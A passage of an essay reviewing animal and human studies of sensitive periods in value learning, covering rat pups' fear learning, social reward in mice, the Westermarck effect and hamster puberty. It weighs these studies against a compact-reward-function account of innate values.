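|---|---|
| Day 8, untreated | Approach |
| Day 8, with corticosterone injected into the amygdala | Avoidance |
| Days 10–15, alone | Avoidance |
| Days 10–15, with a drug blocking corticosterone's action in the amygdala | No avoidance |
| Days 10–15, with a calm mother | Approach |
| Days 10–15, with a frightened mother | Avoidance |

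Upton and Sullivan found that corticosterone has this effect only between days 6 and 15. Before day 6, the amygdala is too immature to respond even to an injection. They also trained pups aged 7 and 8 days with extra corticosterone, which made them learn to fear the smell. When the same pups were trained again without the extra hormone, they learned to prefer it, so the early dose had not ended the sensitive period.

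The mother affects the switch through the pup's hormones. Between days 10 and 15, her presence reduces noradrenaline release in the part of the pup's hypothalamus that starts the stress response. This keeps corticosterone low, so the amygdala doesn't take part in the learning and the pup becomes attracted to the smell. Stephanie Moriceau and Sullivan tested this explanation in 2006 by restoring the pups' corticosterone while the mother was still there. The pups then learned to avoid the smell, as *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes.

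A frightened mother has the opposite effect, because she gives off an alarm scent that raises the pup's corticosterone. Pups can learn from her fear before they can learn from their own pain. *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours* cites experiments in which pups 6 or 7 days old learned to avoid a smell that their mother had learned to fear. This somewhat resembles how laboratory monkeys learned about snakes from another monkey's panic, except that the pups probably rely on scent.

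Something similar may happen in people. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* reports that children who went through fear conditioning with their mother present came to prefer the cue, while those who went through it alone came to avoid it.

### Attachment to a rough mother

A mother rat sometimes handles her pups roughly or steps on them as she enters or leaves the nest. A pup that learned from this to avoid her smell would lose its only source of milk and warmth. Sullivan's group therefore thinks that evolution favoured pups that attach to their mother however she treats them. Once a pup can walk, it meets dangers away from the nest and benefits from learning to avoid them.

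This explanation, like the one for why rats link taste with illness, came after the results. But it accounts for some details that late brain development alone would not, such as the older pup's return to infantile learning when its mother is beside it. If avoidance is useful only when the pup is on its own, it makes sense for the switch to depend on her presence.

Bad treatment can also shorten the sensitive period. In one set of experiments, researchers gave mothers too little nesting material from day 8 to day 12 after birth. The mothers trampled and roughly handled their pups more often and nurtured them less, although the pups still gained weight normally. The pups' corticosterone rose, partly because they got it from their mother's milk, and they began to learn fear early. So pups become more able to learn to avoid a bad mother when her treatment raises their stress hormones for long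 enough.

### Whether the shock is a punishment

Perhaps the shock is a punishment at both ages, but the young pup does not learn from it as an older pup would. Or perhaps the reward function itself changes, so that moderate pain counts as good for the first nine days and bad after that. Which explanation is right matters for the compact-reward proposal, because a reward function that changes with age would fit it well.

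Young pups feel the shock. Santiago and colleagues report that neither a failure to detect pain nor a different pain threshold explains the preference. But pain is a punishment only if it discourages whatever came before it.

Evidence on noradrenaline suggests that the shock also acts as a reward. In young pups, a cluster of brainstem cells called the locus coeruleus releases large amounts of noradrenaline into the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. *From circuits to behavior* reports that noradrenaline in the bulb is necessary and sufficient for pups to learn a smell. Milk, stroking and shock could therefore all train the bulb through the same signal. A signal that strengthens approach is a reward, even if a painful event caused it. *Animal Models for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders* reports that the release declines at the end of the early period, as receptors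 that restrain it begin to work.

Pain can evidently punish rats even before day 10 in some circumstances. *From circuits to behavior* notes that pups in their first week can learn avoidance if the shock is strong or if they feel ill. Gemberling and Domjan's one-day-old pups learned to avoid smooth cardboard after a shock. The shocks in these experiments may have differed in strength, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

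A small model shows how both signals could operate together. Suppose the pup learns attraction (A) and fear (F) separately, and its tendency to approach a smell is A − F:

new A = A + α_A × (n − A)

new F = F + α_F × (p − F)

Here n is the noradrenaline signal, p is the pain signal and the two αs are learning rates. In this example, each shock produces a pain signal of 1 at both ages. In a week-old pup it also produces an n of 1, but α_F is 0 because corticosterone is low. If α_A is 0.2, five shocks bring A to 0.67 and leave F at 0, so the pup approaches the smell. If n is 0 and α_F is 0.2 in an older pup that is alone, five shocks bring F to 0.67 and leave A at 0, so the pup avoids the smell.

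A defender of the compact-reward proposal could replace this model with a single estimate and a reward of +1 when corticosterone is low and −1 when it is high. After five shocks, that version also gives 0.67 for the young pup and −0.67 for the older one, so measuring approach to the smell can't distinguish the two models. A better test would be whether a young pup repeats a movement that brings on a shock. It should if the shock is rewarding in general, but there is no reason to expect this if noradrenaline only drives learning about smells in the bulb.

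The amygdala evidence fits the model with two estimates better. Corticosterone acts inside the amygdala, where Byrnes places his fear predictor, and seems to determine whether that predictor can learn. This fits quite well with Byrnes's suggestion that the Steering Subsystem can reduce a predictor's learning rate to zero. But the mother's presence also suppresses dopamine release in the pup, according to *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology*, so the training signal may change too. The reward and the learning probably both change. Two pups can certainly end up with opposite values after the same shock, but it isn't clear that they receive the same reward.

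### Adolescent mice and the smell of company

A much slower change affects what mice learn from company. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, measured it with a place-preference test. They first timed how long a mouse spent on each side of a box that had a different kind of bedding on each side. The mouse then lived with its cage mates on one bedding for 24 hours and alone on the other for 24 hours, before returning to the box for half an hour. If it now spent more time on the bedding it had shared with its cage mates, it had learned to prefer something associated with other mice.

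The researchers tested male mice at 14 ages, from 21 to 112 days, with each mouse tested at only one age. The preference was greatest at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and then declined until the researchers judged the period closed at 98 days. Females followed a similar course. The decline is much clearer in the averages than in individual mice. When the same laboratory later fitted a curve to the scores, age accounted for only about 11% of the variation.

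Mice aged 42 and 98 days learned equally strong preferences for a place where they had received cocaine, so a general loss of interest in rewards cannot explain the decline. *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* (2025) found weaker place preferences in middle and late adolescence than in adulthood, with no sign that the difference depended on the type of reward. That is hard to reconcile with an adolescent peak specific to company, although differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

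Nardou and colleagues traced the decline to oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward, oxytocin lastingly weakens certain connections. This effect was much smaller in brain slices from 90-day-old mice than in slices from 40-day-olds. The older mice had no fewer oxytocin fibres reaching the region, so its cells probably responded less to oxytocin.

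The team then gave 96-day-old mice one dose of MDMA (ecstasy), which makes the brain release oxytocin. Two days later, when the drug had left their bodies, the mice again learned to prefer the social bedding. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens prevented this. Stimulating the oxytocin fibres there with light for half an hour had the same effect as MDMA. Cocaine did not reopen the period, and neither did MDMA if the mouse was alone when it received it.

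Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, got similar results with four drugs that, unlike MDMA, are not known for making people feel sociable. This makes it less likely that the mice given MDMA simply learned to enjoy their cage mates while drugged.

| Drug | How long people feel its effects | How long the period stayed open in mice |
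|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | At least 2 days, but less than a week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks, closed by the third |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks, closed by the fourth |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | 3 weeks, closed by the fourth |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | At least 4 weeks |

The drugs whose effects last longest in people also kept the period open longest in mice. This pattern is based on only five drugs, and the human and mouse figures come from separate studies.

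Both papers come from Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The 2023 experiments repeated the laboratory's own earlier finding with MDMA, and new groups of untreated adults again failed to learn the preference. In a different laboratory, Heifets, Salgado and colleagues (2019) separated the drug's sociable effects from its rewarding ones in *Distinct neural mechanisms for the prosocial and rewarding properties of MDMA*, but they did not test whether a sensitive period reopens.

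It is also uncertain whether "social reward learning" changes because of the reward or the learning. An adult mouse may enjoy company less than an adolescent does, or enjoy it just as much without coming to value the bedding. The test measures only the preference for bedding, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The weaker response to oxytocin suggests that the learning changes, since oxytocin still arrives but the connections no longer adjust to it. If so, two adults could spend the same pleasant day with the same companions, and only the one given LSD a week earlier would form a new preference.

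### How sensitive periods close

Much of what neuroscientists know about the closing of sensitive periods comes from vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for a while. When they reopened it, most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same treatment had no such effect in an adult cat. Later researchers, working mostly on rodents, pieced together the following sequence:

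1. At first the cells that inhibit their neighbours are immature, and the cortex cannot easily use differences between the two eyes' signals to reorganise itself.
2. These inhibitory cells mature and the window opens. Connections from the more active eye now grow stronger, while those from a closed eye weaken.
3. Perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars, form around many of the inhibitory cells. The nets help to hold existing connections in place, and further change becomes difficult.

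In 1998 Takao Hensch and his colleagues studied mice that lacked one of the enzymes for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The window opened in these mice only after the researchers gave them diazepam, which strengthens inhibition. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and his colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, and closing one eye could again change how the cells responded.

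Nothing in this sequence involves reward, and it poorly describes what happens to rat pups at day 10. A pup with its mother can return to the earlier kind of learning within minutes, whereas nets take days to form. The pups' switch depends on a hormone that brings a second circuit into use.

The sequence fits a later change in fear better. In *From Resilience to Vulnerability*, rats twice heard a noise followed by a shock. Just afterwards, 16-day-old rats feared the noise as much as 23-day-olds did. Two days later, the younger rats' fear had dropped sharply, but the older rats' fear had not. Young rats also lose fear more completely when the noise is repeated without a shock. Fear lost this way can return in a new place, but *Effects of Early Life Stress on the Developing Basolateral Amygdala-Prefrontal Cortex Circuit* reports that this happens only in animals more than three weeks old.

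Nets form in the amygdala at about the same time. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and her colleagues dissolved them in adult mice before teaching the mice to fear a sound. When they later played the sound without shocks, the mice lost their fear as completely as infants do. This is good evidence that nets help a learned value last, although dissolving them did not change which values the mice could acquire.

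For social learning, the evidence is only a correlation so far. Nardou and colleagues found 65 genes whose activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between mice with an open period and mice with a closed one. Several of these genes help build or remodel the extracellular matrix, the material around cells from which perineuronal nets form. The researchers suggest that psychedelic drugs break down some of this matrix, which lets oxytocin alter connections again. This part of the study used three mice per group, and the changes in gene activity might be a result of the reopening rather than a cause. To show that the matrix keeps the period closed, someone would need to dissolve it in the nucleus accumbens of adult mice, without giving a psychedelic, and see whether the mice again learned to prefer the bedding they had shared.

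## Children reared together: the Westermarck effect

Rat pups act on what they have learned almost at once, but what people learn from childhood company may have no visible effect until adulthood. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed an innate aversion to sex between "persons living very closely together from early childhood", whether or not they are related. He thought that no instinct could distinguish relatives from other people, but that one based on childhood company would usually apply to brothers and sisters. He believed the aversion had evolved because inbreeding harms offspring.

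For much of the twentieth century, few social scientists agreed with Westermarck. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, attribute this partly to Sigmund Freud, who held that incestuous desire comes first and that taboos suppress it. Studies of ordinary families cannot settle the matter, because most siblings are related, grow up together and know that sex between them is forbidden. Researchers needed unrelated people who had grown up together, much as Kendrick needed lambs raised by goats.

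### Little daughters-in-law

Until the mid-twentieth century, Taiwanese parents could find a wife for their son in two ways. In a major marriage, the couple were young adults who usually first met on their wedding day. In a minor marriage, the parents adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her as their future daughter-in-law. Many of these girls nursed at the same breast as their future husbands.

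In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf describes more than forty years of work on these couples. He reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from the Japanese colonial government's household registers. Women who had joined their husband's family at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours whether any of 551 women had had affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had one. Gossip is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the registers.

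Wolf then compared minor marriages with one another, using data on women born between 1890 and 1920. The last column below subtracts five births for every divorce, his rough guess at how many children a divorced woman would have had if she had stayed married.

| Wife's age when she met her future husband | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Births after subtracting for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
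| 2 | 210 | 159 |
| 4 | 238 | 176 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 8 | 242 | 222 |
| 10 | 265 | 220 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

Even without the adjustment, women who arrived as babies had about a third fewer births than those who arrived at 12. Births rise most steeply with age at arrival over the first few years, but the effect doesn't stop abruptly at any age.

The husband's age when the girl arrived mattered much less. If she came as a baby, births differed little whether he was one or seven, although they rose if he was eight or older. About 5% of the brides had arrived before their husbands were born, because some couples adopted a girl believing she would help them have a son. These marriages produced nearly as few births, with 193 per 1,000 years of marriage, against 180 when the wife arrived as a baby and the husband was under five. Wolf concluded that men and women are equally sensitive to early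 association, and that the strength of the aversion depends mainly on how old the *younger* partner was when they met. In his revised version of the hypothesis, the effect requires living and playing together before the age of ten and is strongest before three.

He was less sure why, but suggested that a small child becomes attached to an older companion, who responds by caring for the child, and that both feelings evolved to exclude sexual interest. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby pointed out that children increasingly play with their own sex from about the age of three, so a girl who arrives later may spend less time with the boy. The anthropologist Hill Gates suspected that children who nurse from the same woman come to smell alike, and that this makes them avoid each other as adults. Her idea would explain why the first two years matter so much, but not why a girl who arrives at five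 is affected at all.

### Resentful brides

Wolf considered and rejected explanations based on the brides' unhappiness. A girl might resent her adoptive family's son if the family treated him better than her. Neighbours also looked down on minor marriages, which lacked the ceremony and property that came with major ones.

The status of the marriage can't explain differences among minor marriages, since all of these brides had made the less respectable kind of match. Resentment is harder to exclude, because a girl who arrived as a baby had more years to build it up. But if resentment were the cause, age of arrival should also have mattered for girls who arrived before their husbands were born, and among them it made no consistent difference. This is only modest evidence against resentment, because there were few such marriages and their figures vary erratically.

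Another objection, from Dwight Read, is that families brought the two children up as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time of the wedding, so the marriage required them to break the incest taboo. This could produce the same pattern, since a girl who arrives at ten knows that she has not always been a sister. But when Wolf arrived in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty in his field area had married this way, so an adopted girl would have had plenty of chances to guess what was planned for her.

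Justine McCabe found a similar pattern without adoption. In a Lebanese village in the 1970s, she studied men who had married their father's brother's daughter, often after growing up with her. These couples had 23% fewer children than other couples and four times the divorce rate. Cousins are related, though, so inbreeding could explain some of the difference in the number of children.

Shor and Simchai accept that fertility may reflect attraction but object to the word "aversion". They argue that some sexual interest must have survived, because couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average. That doesn't quite follow, since Taiwanese wives had very little power to refuse sex and parents wanted grandsons. But we can't tell from the registers whether the couples felt disgust, indifference or only a mild lack of enthusiasm.

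### Marriages on the kibbutz

Until the 1980s, children on most Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, grew up in groups of the same age. They ate, bathed and slept in a children's house and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Yonina Talmon studied marriages among the second generation of three kibbutzim, according to a textbook from Pearson. Shepher (1971), in *Mate selection among second-generation kibbutz adolescents*, extended this work to 2,769 marriages across the whole kibbutz movement and reported none between members of the same peer group.

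Later accounts give a slightly different count. Shor and Simchai report that 14 couples came from the same group, but none had been together throughout their first six years. Shepher concluded that a kind of negative imprinting is complete by age six. He settled on that cutoff after seeing the data, and Wolf's figures don't support it because they keep rising well past six.

Whether 14 is a small number depends on how many other people were available. Shepher expected about 4% of marriages to fall within a peer group, which would be about 110 couples. Suppose a young man has six women in his group and picks a wife at random from the eligible women he knows. If he knows 150, the chance that he picks one of the six is 4%. If he knows 1,200, the chance is only 0.5%, which would give about 14 couples overall. Nearly everyone served in the army before marrying, so 1,200 is not absurd. John Hartung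 reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that marriages within groups were about as common as chance would predict.

It is harder to explain by chance why none of the 14 couples had been in the same group from the start. If half the pairs in a typical group had shared their first six years, the chance that no couple would come from that half is about 1 in 16,000. Groups were usually stable, so the true proportion was probably higher and the chance even lower. But a social rule could still be responsible if people thought of lifelong groupmates as siblings and of newcomers as possible partners.

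Shepher thought there was no such rule and that parents would have welcomed these marriages, but his only evidence of their approval was one parent's joke. Talmon herself wrote that the groups discouraged exclusive love affairs, and other researchers described outright taboos. Some of the people Shor and Simchai interviewed had heard others compare a relationship within the group to incest.

### Asking people how they felt

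Marriage counts leave out attraction that people never act on. Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had lived in the communal system from birth until at least age six. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another 20% moderate attraction. About 43% were indifferent, and only two people, both women, reported aversion. Half of the 60 said they had not wanted to damage the group. Shor and Simchai think this is the main reason people avoid romance in any small, close group they cannot easily leave.

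The result is strong evidence against a universal aversion but weaker evidence against reduced attraction, because people counted as attracted if they found even one groupmate attractive. The interviewees had about six groupmates of the opposite sex, so if each groupmate had the same independent chance of attracting them, a 12% chance would produce the overall figure of 53%. Nobody knows whether 12% is low, because the interviewers did not ask how often the same people found outsiders attractive. The sample was also not random, and the older interviewees were recalling feelings from half a century earlier.

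Alexandra Maryanski and two colleagues objected that many of the interviewees had grown up in a diluted version of the kibbutz, with more time at home. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answered that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six. But they don't deny that growing up together affects attraction, and they think that habituation, the ordinary loss of interest in what is familiar, very probably plays a part.

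### Two ways to recognise a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, measured sexual aversion and altruism in more than 600 people. They propose that the brain keeps an estimate of relatedness, the kinship index, for each familiar person, and that a higher index increases the desire to help that person and reduces sexual attraction. Habituation should also make people less interested in anyone they know too well, but there is no obvious reason why it should make them more willing to donate a kidney to that person.

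They think the index depends on two kinds of evidence. An older child can see his mother caring for a newborn, who is then very probably his sibling. A younger child was not there when her older brother was born, so she has to rely on how many years they live together while their parents care for them.

The researchers asked people how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others rated how disgusting they would find sex with a sibling, or ranked sibling incest among other wrongs. The table gives each measure's correlation with years lived together before age 18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

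| Measure | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (men's ratings) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

Years of living together predicted all four measures in people without the newborn cue and none of them in people with it. If the brain simply added the two cues together, extra years would have mattered to both groups. From the graphs, Lieberman and colleagues estimate that 14 to 18 years of shared residence raise the index about as far as the newborn cue does. A simplified version, taking 16 as the middle of that range, is

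K = 1 if the person saw their mother care for the newborn

K = D / 16 otherwise, up to a maximum of 1

where K is the kinship index and D is the number of years together. A brother who saw his mother nurse his sister has a K of 1 for her from the start. After eight years, hers for him is only 0.5. The same childhood therefore teaches the two of them different things.

This may explain some of Wolf's results. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together generally predicted people's feelings better than the age at which they started living together, which is evidence against a short early window. They suggest that the newborn cue could have made it look as if such a window existed. A boy whose mother is nursing an adopted baby gets the cue whether he is one or seven, but he doesn't get it if the girl is four when she arrives. It remains unclear why the effect was weaker when the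 boy was eight or older.

The correlations are modest, and the newborn cue is partly an assumption, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they had seen. They counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling since its birth and was certain they had the same biological mother. Most older siblings without the cue were therefore describing step-siblings or half-siblings, whom they might have treated differently for other reasons. The cue still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how they were related.

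People with older step-siblings or adoptive siblings make a better test, because they know there is no blood tie. Years together still predicted their altruism (0.38) and the men's disgust (0.47), although these figures come from only 22 and 16 pairs. But among all the younger siblings, belief in a blood tie predicted altruism better than years together did when the researchers tested each with the other held constant.

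### Classmates, siblings and taboo

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel later studied the same questions on the kibbutz. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews their 2012 surveys of 49 people. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with longer, as the kinship index predicts, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with longer. Nobody has a good explanation for the result in women.

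The participants also rated how wrong various acts were, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister scored 3.76 on average, and sex between two kibbutz classmates scored 8.86. Yet they had spent far more of their childhood with their classmates than with their siblings, who usually lived in another children's house. Shor takes the difference as a sign that the incest taboo is more powerful than the effect of growing up together.

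That seems right for moral judgments, which people learn partly by being told, but it is less clear for feelings. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people exaggerated their sexual disgust toward siblings to seem normal. Shor mentions the possibility that a visiting child could tell a new baby was the mother's by smelling traces of breastfeeding on her skin. But he grants that marriages in Taiwan and Lebanon showed reduced attraction even though families encouraged or forced them, which a taboo on such marriages cannot easily explain. *Beyond Westermarck* gives this evidence less weight, arguing that neither Taiwan nor the kibbutz provides a genuine test. It adds that growing up together cannot explain why parents and children avoid incest, and considers shared mothering and resemblance to the mother as alternative explanations.

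In 2010 the psychologists Chris Fraley and Michael Marks revived Freud's side of the argument. In their experiments, people found strangers more attractive after a picture of their own opposite-sex parent flashed up too briefly to notice. They also preferred faces secretly blended with their own. The preference reversed when people knew about the implied family tie, as would be expected if a taboo were suppressing an attraction. A reply in the same journal, *The Relationship Between Familial Resemblance and Sexual Attraction* (2011), starts from the prediction that any species whose close relatives interact as adults should have evolved ways to avoid inbreeding.

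Even if their results are right, these experiments don't test Westermarck's rule, because the participants hadn't grown up with the people whose faces they saw on the screen. The results do suggest that resemblance alone doesn't put people off.

### What the genes would have to specify

If Lieberman and colleagues are right, genes have to specify the two cues, which cue takes priority, how long years of living together keep counting, and the direction of each response (towards helping, away from sex), but not a list of relatives. These instructions could be quite short. *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2013) uses sexual aversion to siblings as an example of something that a few primary rewards and a general ability to learn could not produce. That may be right, but the extra machinery might take no more genetic information to specify than a reward rule.

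The system also relies heavily on ordinary learning, because a child has to learn to recognise her mother and tell the people around her apart before the system can count the years she has spent living with any one of them. Kulveit's account of bodily signals had trouble with values about "my sister", and the kinship index offers a way around this. If genes can build a system that assigns a number to whichever person the mother is nursing, they don't have to specify where the concept of a sister is in the brain.

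Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child cannot learn which cues indicate kinship, because she would already need to know who her relatives were. Adults can tell her, so the argument depends on the evidence that years of living together matter even when people know they are not related.

Ordinary learning from reward also has trouble explaining the timing of the aversion. The aversion is to an act the children have not tried, so they have had no reward or punishment from which to estimate its value. A general estimate of how pleasant someone's company is can't explain it either, because that estimate would have to rise to make a sister worth helping and fall to make her unattractive.

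A defender of the compact-reward proposal can put the index inside the reward function instead. The reward an adult would get from sex with person i might be

r = b − cKᵢ

where b is the ordinary reward and c is the strength of the aversion. With invented values of 1 for b and 2 for c, the reward is 1 for a stranger and −1 for a full sibling. The function is the same for everyone, and childhood fills in a slot for each person. One can equally call this a timed learning rule, in which company during a certain period sets K and K later changes what a person wants. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

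But they suggest different places to look for a genetic difference. Suppose two women each lived with a stepbrother from age 10 to 18. In the first woman, years of living together count until age 18, so her K for him is 0.5 and r is 0. In the second, a gene stops the count at age 10, so K is 0 and r is 1. Both had the same childhood rewards and have the same b and c, but only the second could later find her stepbrother attractive. The defender can call the counting rule part of the reward function, but then "reward" includes a process that runs for years without rewarding anything.

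## Hamsters and teenagers: puberty changes what is rewarding

Young children have little sexual interest in anyone, including children they didn't grow up with. In the formula for sibling aversion, r = b − cK, the ordinary reward from sex, b, is close to 0 in childhood and rises at puberty without being taught. Similarly, male hamsters ignore the sexual scent of females when young and seek it out as adults.

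Defenders of the compact-reward proposal accept this. Byrnes strongly believes that the innate reward function differs between stages of life because of development rather than learning, and gives the rise in sex drive at puberty as his example. Pope takes a similar view of sexual desire. When Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory assumes genes have most of their influence before birth, Pope replied that the reward system keeps influencing people throughout their lives.

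Puberty begins in the hypothalamus, part of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, when certain neurons start releasing a hormone called GnRH in pulses. The pituitary gland responds by releasing two more hormones, which cause the testes or ovaries to make sex hormones such as testosterone and oestrogen. These travel in the blood to the brain, where they attach to receptors inside cells and switch genes on and off.

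### Lasting and temporary effects

In 1959 Charles Phoenix and his colleagues injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone. *Sex Differences in the Development of the Rodent Corticolimbic System* recounts that the daughters showed male sexual behaviour as adults. Females first given testosterone in adulthood did not change this way.

Biologists explain the difference by distinguishing organizational from activational effects of hormones. An organizational effect is a lasting change to neural circuits, usually made during a limited period of development. An activational effect lasts only while the hormone is present. *Organizational effects of testosterone on the number of mating partners* points out that activational effects can depend on organizational ones, because early exposure may make an adult more sensitive to the hormone.

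Researchers first looked for organizational effects around birth. A male rodent's testosterone peaks shortly before birth and again just after it, then soon falls. In 2004 Cheryl Sisk and Douglas Foster argued that puberty is a second organizational period, when sex hormones both activate adult behaviour and finish shaping the circuits for it. To test this, experimenters need animals that go without these hormones during puberty and receive them later.

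### Hamsters that miss puberty

Adult male Syrian hamsters rub scent glands on their flanks against nearby surfaces to signal dominance to other males. This flank marking depends on testosterone. But Castaneda, Whitten and colleagues (2025) report in *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents* that if a male is castrated before puberty, giving him testosterone as an adult does not make him flank mark. Testosterone in adulthood can't replace something that normally happens during puberty.

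In a 2009 study, Kalynn Schulz, Sisk and their colleagues castrated young male hamsters and gave them testosterone for 19 days before, during or after the usual age of adolescence. Much later, they gave all the males testosterone again and put them with receptive females. The first treatment increased mating behaviour if it came before or during adolescence, but not after. This looks more like one long period of sensitivity to testosterone that ends by adulthood than a second period that begins at puberty. The distinction would matter little in a normal hamster, because he has little testosterone between early life and puberty.

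Castaneda and colleagues compared the effects of testosterone at different ages. They castrated males at 14 days old or at 52 to 62 days old and implanted pellets that contained either testosterone or only beeswax. Two weeks later, each male met an opponent of his own age for ten minutes. Juveniles and adults given testosterone had similar levels of the hormone, within the normal adult range.

| Behaviour | Effect of testosterone in juveniles | Effect of testosterone in adults |
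|---|---|---|
| Flank marking | No increase | Increase |
| Attacks | Increase | No clear change |
| Raising the tail in submission | Decrease | No clear change |
| Average length of each close contact | About 30 seconds longer | About 18 seconds shorter |

The hormone enlarged the flank glands at both ages, so it was acting on the juveniles' bodies. Hamsters can flank mark from about three weeks of age, so these four-week-old males were old enough to perform the movement.

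The results for contact are the most convincing, because testosterone had opposite effects in juveniles and adults and the difference was large. The results for fighting are weaker. Each group had only about ten animals, and testosterone's effect on an overall score of which male dominated did not differ significantly between juveniles and adults. The adults had also been through a normal puberty, so the experiment can't show whether earlier hormones or growing older had changed them.

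In rats, the timing of exposure to testicular hormones can affect more than sex and fighting. *Peri-pubertal exposure to testicular hormones organizes response to novel environments* reports that males that had these hormones around birth and puberty later spend less time in exposed parts of unfamiliar places and have a smaller hormonal stress response. It also reports that testosterone in adulthood has contrasting effects.

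### A scent that becomes rewarding

Female Syrian hamsters mark their burrow entrances with vaginal secretions shortly before they are ready to mate. The scent attracts adult males so strongly that they may mount an anaesthetised male if a researcher has put the secretions on him. Juvenile males show no such attraction. Bell (2012), in *Neural and Endocrine Mechanisms Underlying Adolescent Maturation of Social Reward*, investigated whether the scent itself becomes rewarding as males mature.

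She used a place-preference test like the one for the mice and their bedding. Over ten days, each male had half-hour sessions that alternated between two compartments. He was alone in the one he had preferred at first, and the scent was in the other. None of the males had mated before. In later experiments she changed the reward, the males' hormones or their dopamine.

| Males | What they met in the less preferred compartment | Did they come to like it more? |
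|---|---|---|
| Normal adults | Female scent | Yes |
| Normal juveniles | Female scent | No |
| Normal juveniles | Fruit-flavoured cereal | Yes |
| Normal juveniles | Cocaine | Yes |
| Adults castrated ten weeks earlier | Female scent | No |
| Castrated adults given testosterone | Female scent | Yes |
| Castrated juveniles given testosterone | Female scent | Yes |
| Castrated juveniles given testosterone and a dopamine blocker | Female scent | No |

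The cereal and cocaine results show that juveniles could learn to prefer a place. The females' scent activated part of the amygdala about as much in juveniles as in adults, so juveniles could also smell it. Castration doesn't impair an adult's sense of smell either, since males castrated long before can still find diluted scent as well as other males can. Bell concludes that the rise in testosterone at puberty makes the scent rewarding without any sexual experience. A week of testosterone before the test began was enough to make the scent rewarding to a three-week-old male.

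This is good evidence, although the groups were small. Only nine normal juveniles received the scent, so the test could have missed a slight liking for it, and Bell allows that they may find it weakly rewarding.

The scent raises an adult male hamster's testosterone, but it can be rewarding without that burst of hormone. The castrated males in Bell's experiments got their testosterone from implanted capsules and had no testes to produce a burst, yet they still came to prefer the scented side. In males with testes, the burst may also add to the reward, because hamsters find testosterone itself rewarding and will work to obtain it.

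The role of dopamine is harder to interpret. *Dopamine Mediates Testosterone-Induced Social Reward in Male Syrian Hamsters* (Bell and Sisk, 2013) reports the experiments with haloperidol, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The highest of three doses was itself unpleasant, but the two lower doses also prevented the preference. Bell tried to check whether the lower doses were unpleasant too, but couldn't tell because untreated hamsters also changed their preferences. Even if the lower doses weren't unpleasant, haloperidol might have stopped the males from enjoying the scent or from learning where they had met it.

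Testosterone makes a receptive female's scent rewarding to juvenile male hamsters, but it does not make them mate with her. Bell, Meerts and Sisk (2013), in *Adolescent brain maturation is necessary for adult‐typical mesocorticolimbic responses*, found that the scent produces the adult pattern of activity in the reward circuit only after adolescence, and that this change does not depend on sex hormones. A juvenile male can therefore find the scent rewarding before his brain responds to it in the adult way, unless the activity marker was too crude to detect the relevant change.

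### One line in the reward function

The scent experiment is easy to write as a reward function that includes the animal's hormones in its state s:

r(scent, s) = 1 if testosterone is high, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a male hamster learns to value the compartment by the same rule and learning rate (0.2) as the girl who grew fond of her grandmother's stew. After five sessions with the scent, his estimate is 0.67 if he has testosterone and 0 if he doesn't. If cereal has a reward of 1 at any age, five sessions with cereal bring both males to 0.67. This model fits the results well and would add only a line or so to Byrnes's pseudocode.

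A change in reward, or in an inborn tendency to approach female scent, explains the males' attraction to it better than a change in learning does. Testosterone could also produce the results above by making males associate the scent with places more readily, a learning bias like the one in Garcia's rats. A juvenile would then enjoy the scent as much as an adult but fail to learn where he had met it. But adult males spend more time licking a bottle that carries the scent than a clean one, which doesn't require remembering a place. Juveniles don't develop this attraction until they are about 40 days old, when their testosterone has risen, though a week of the hormone can bring it on earlier.

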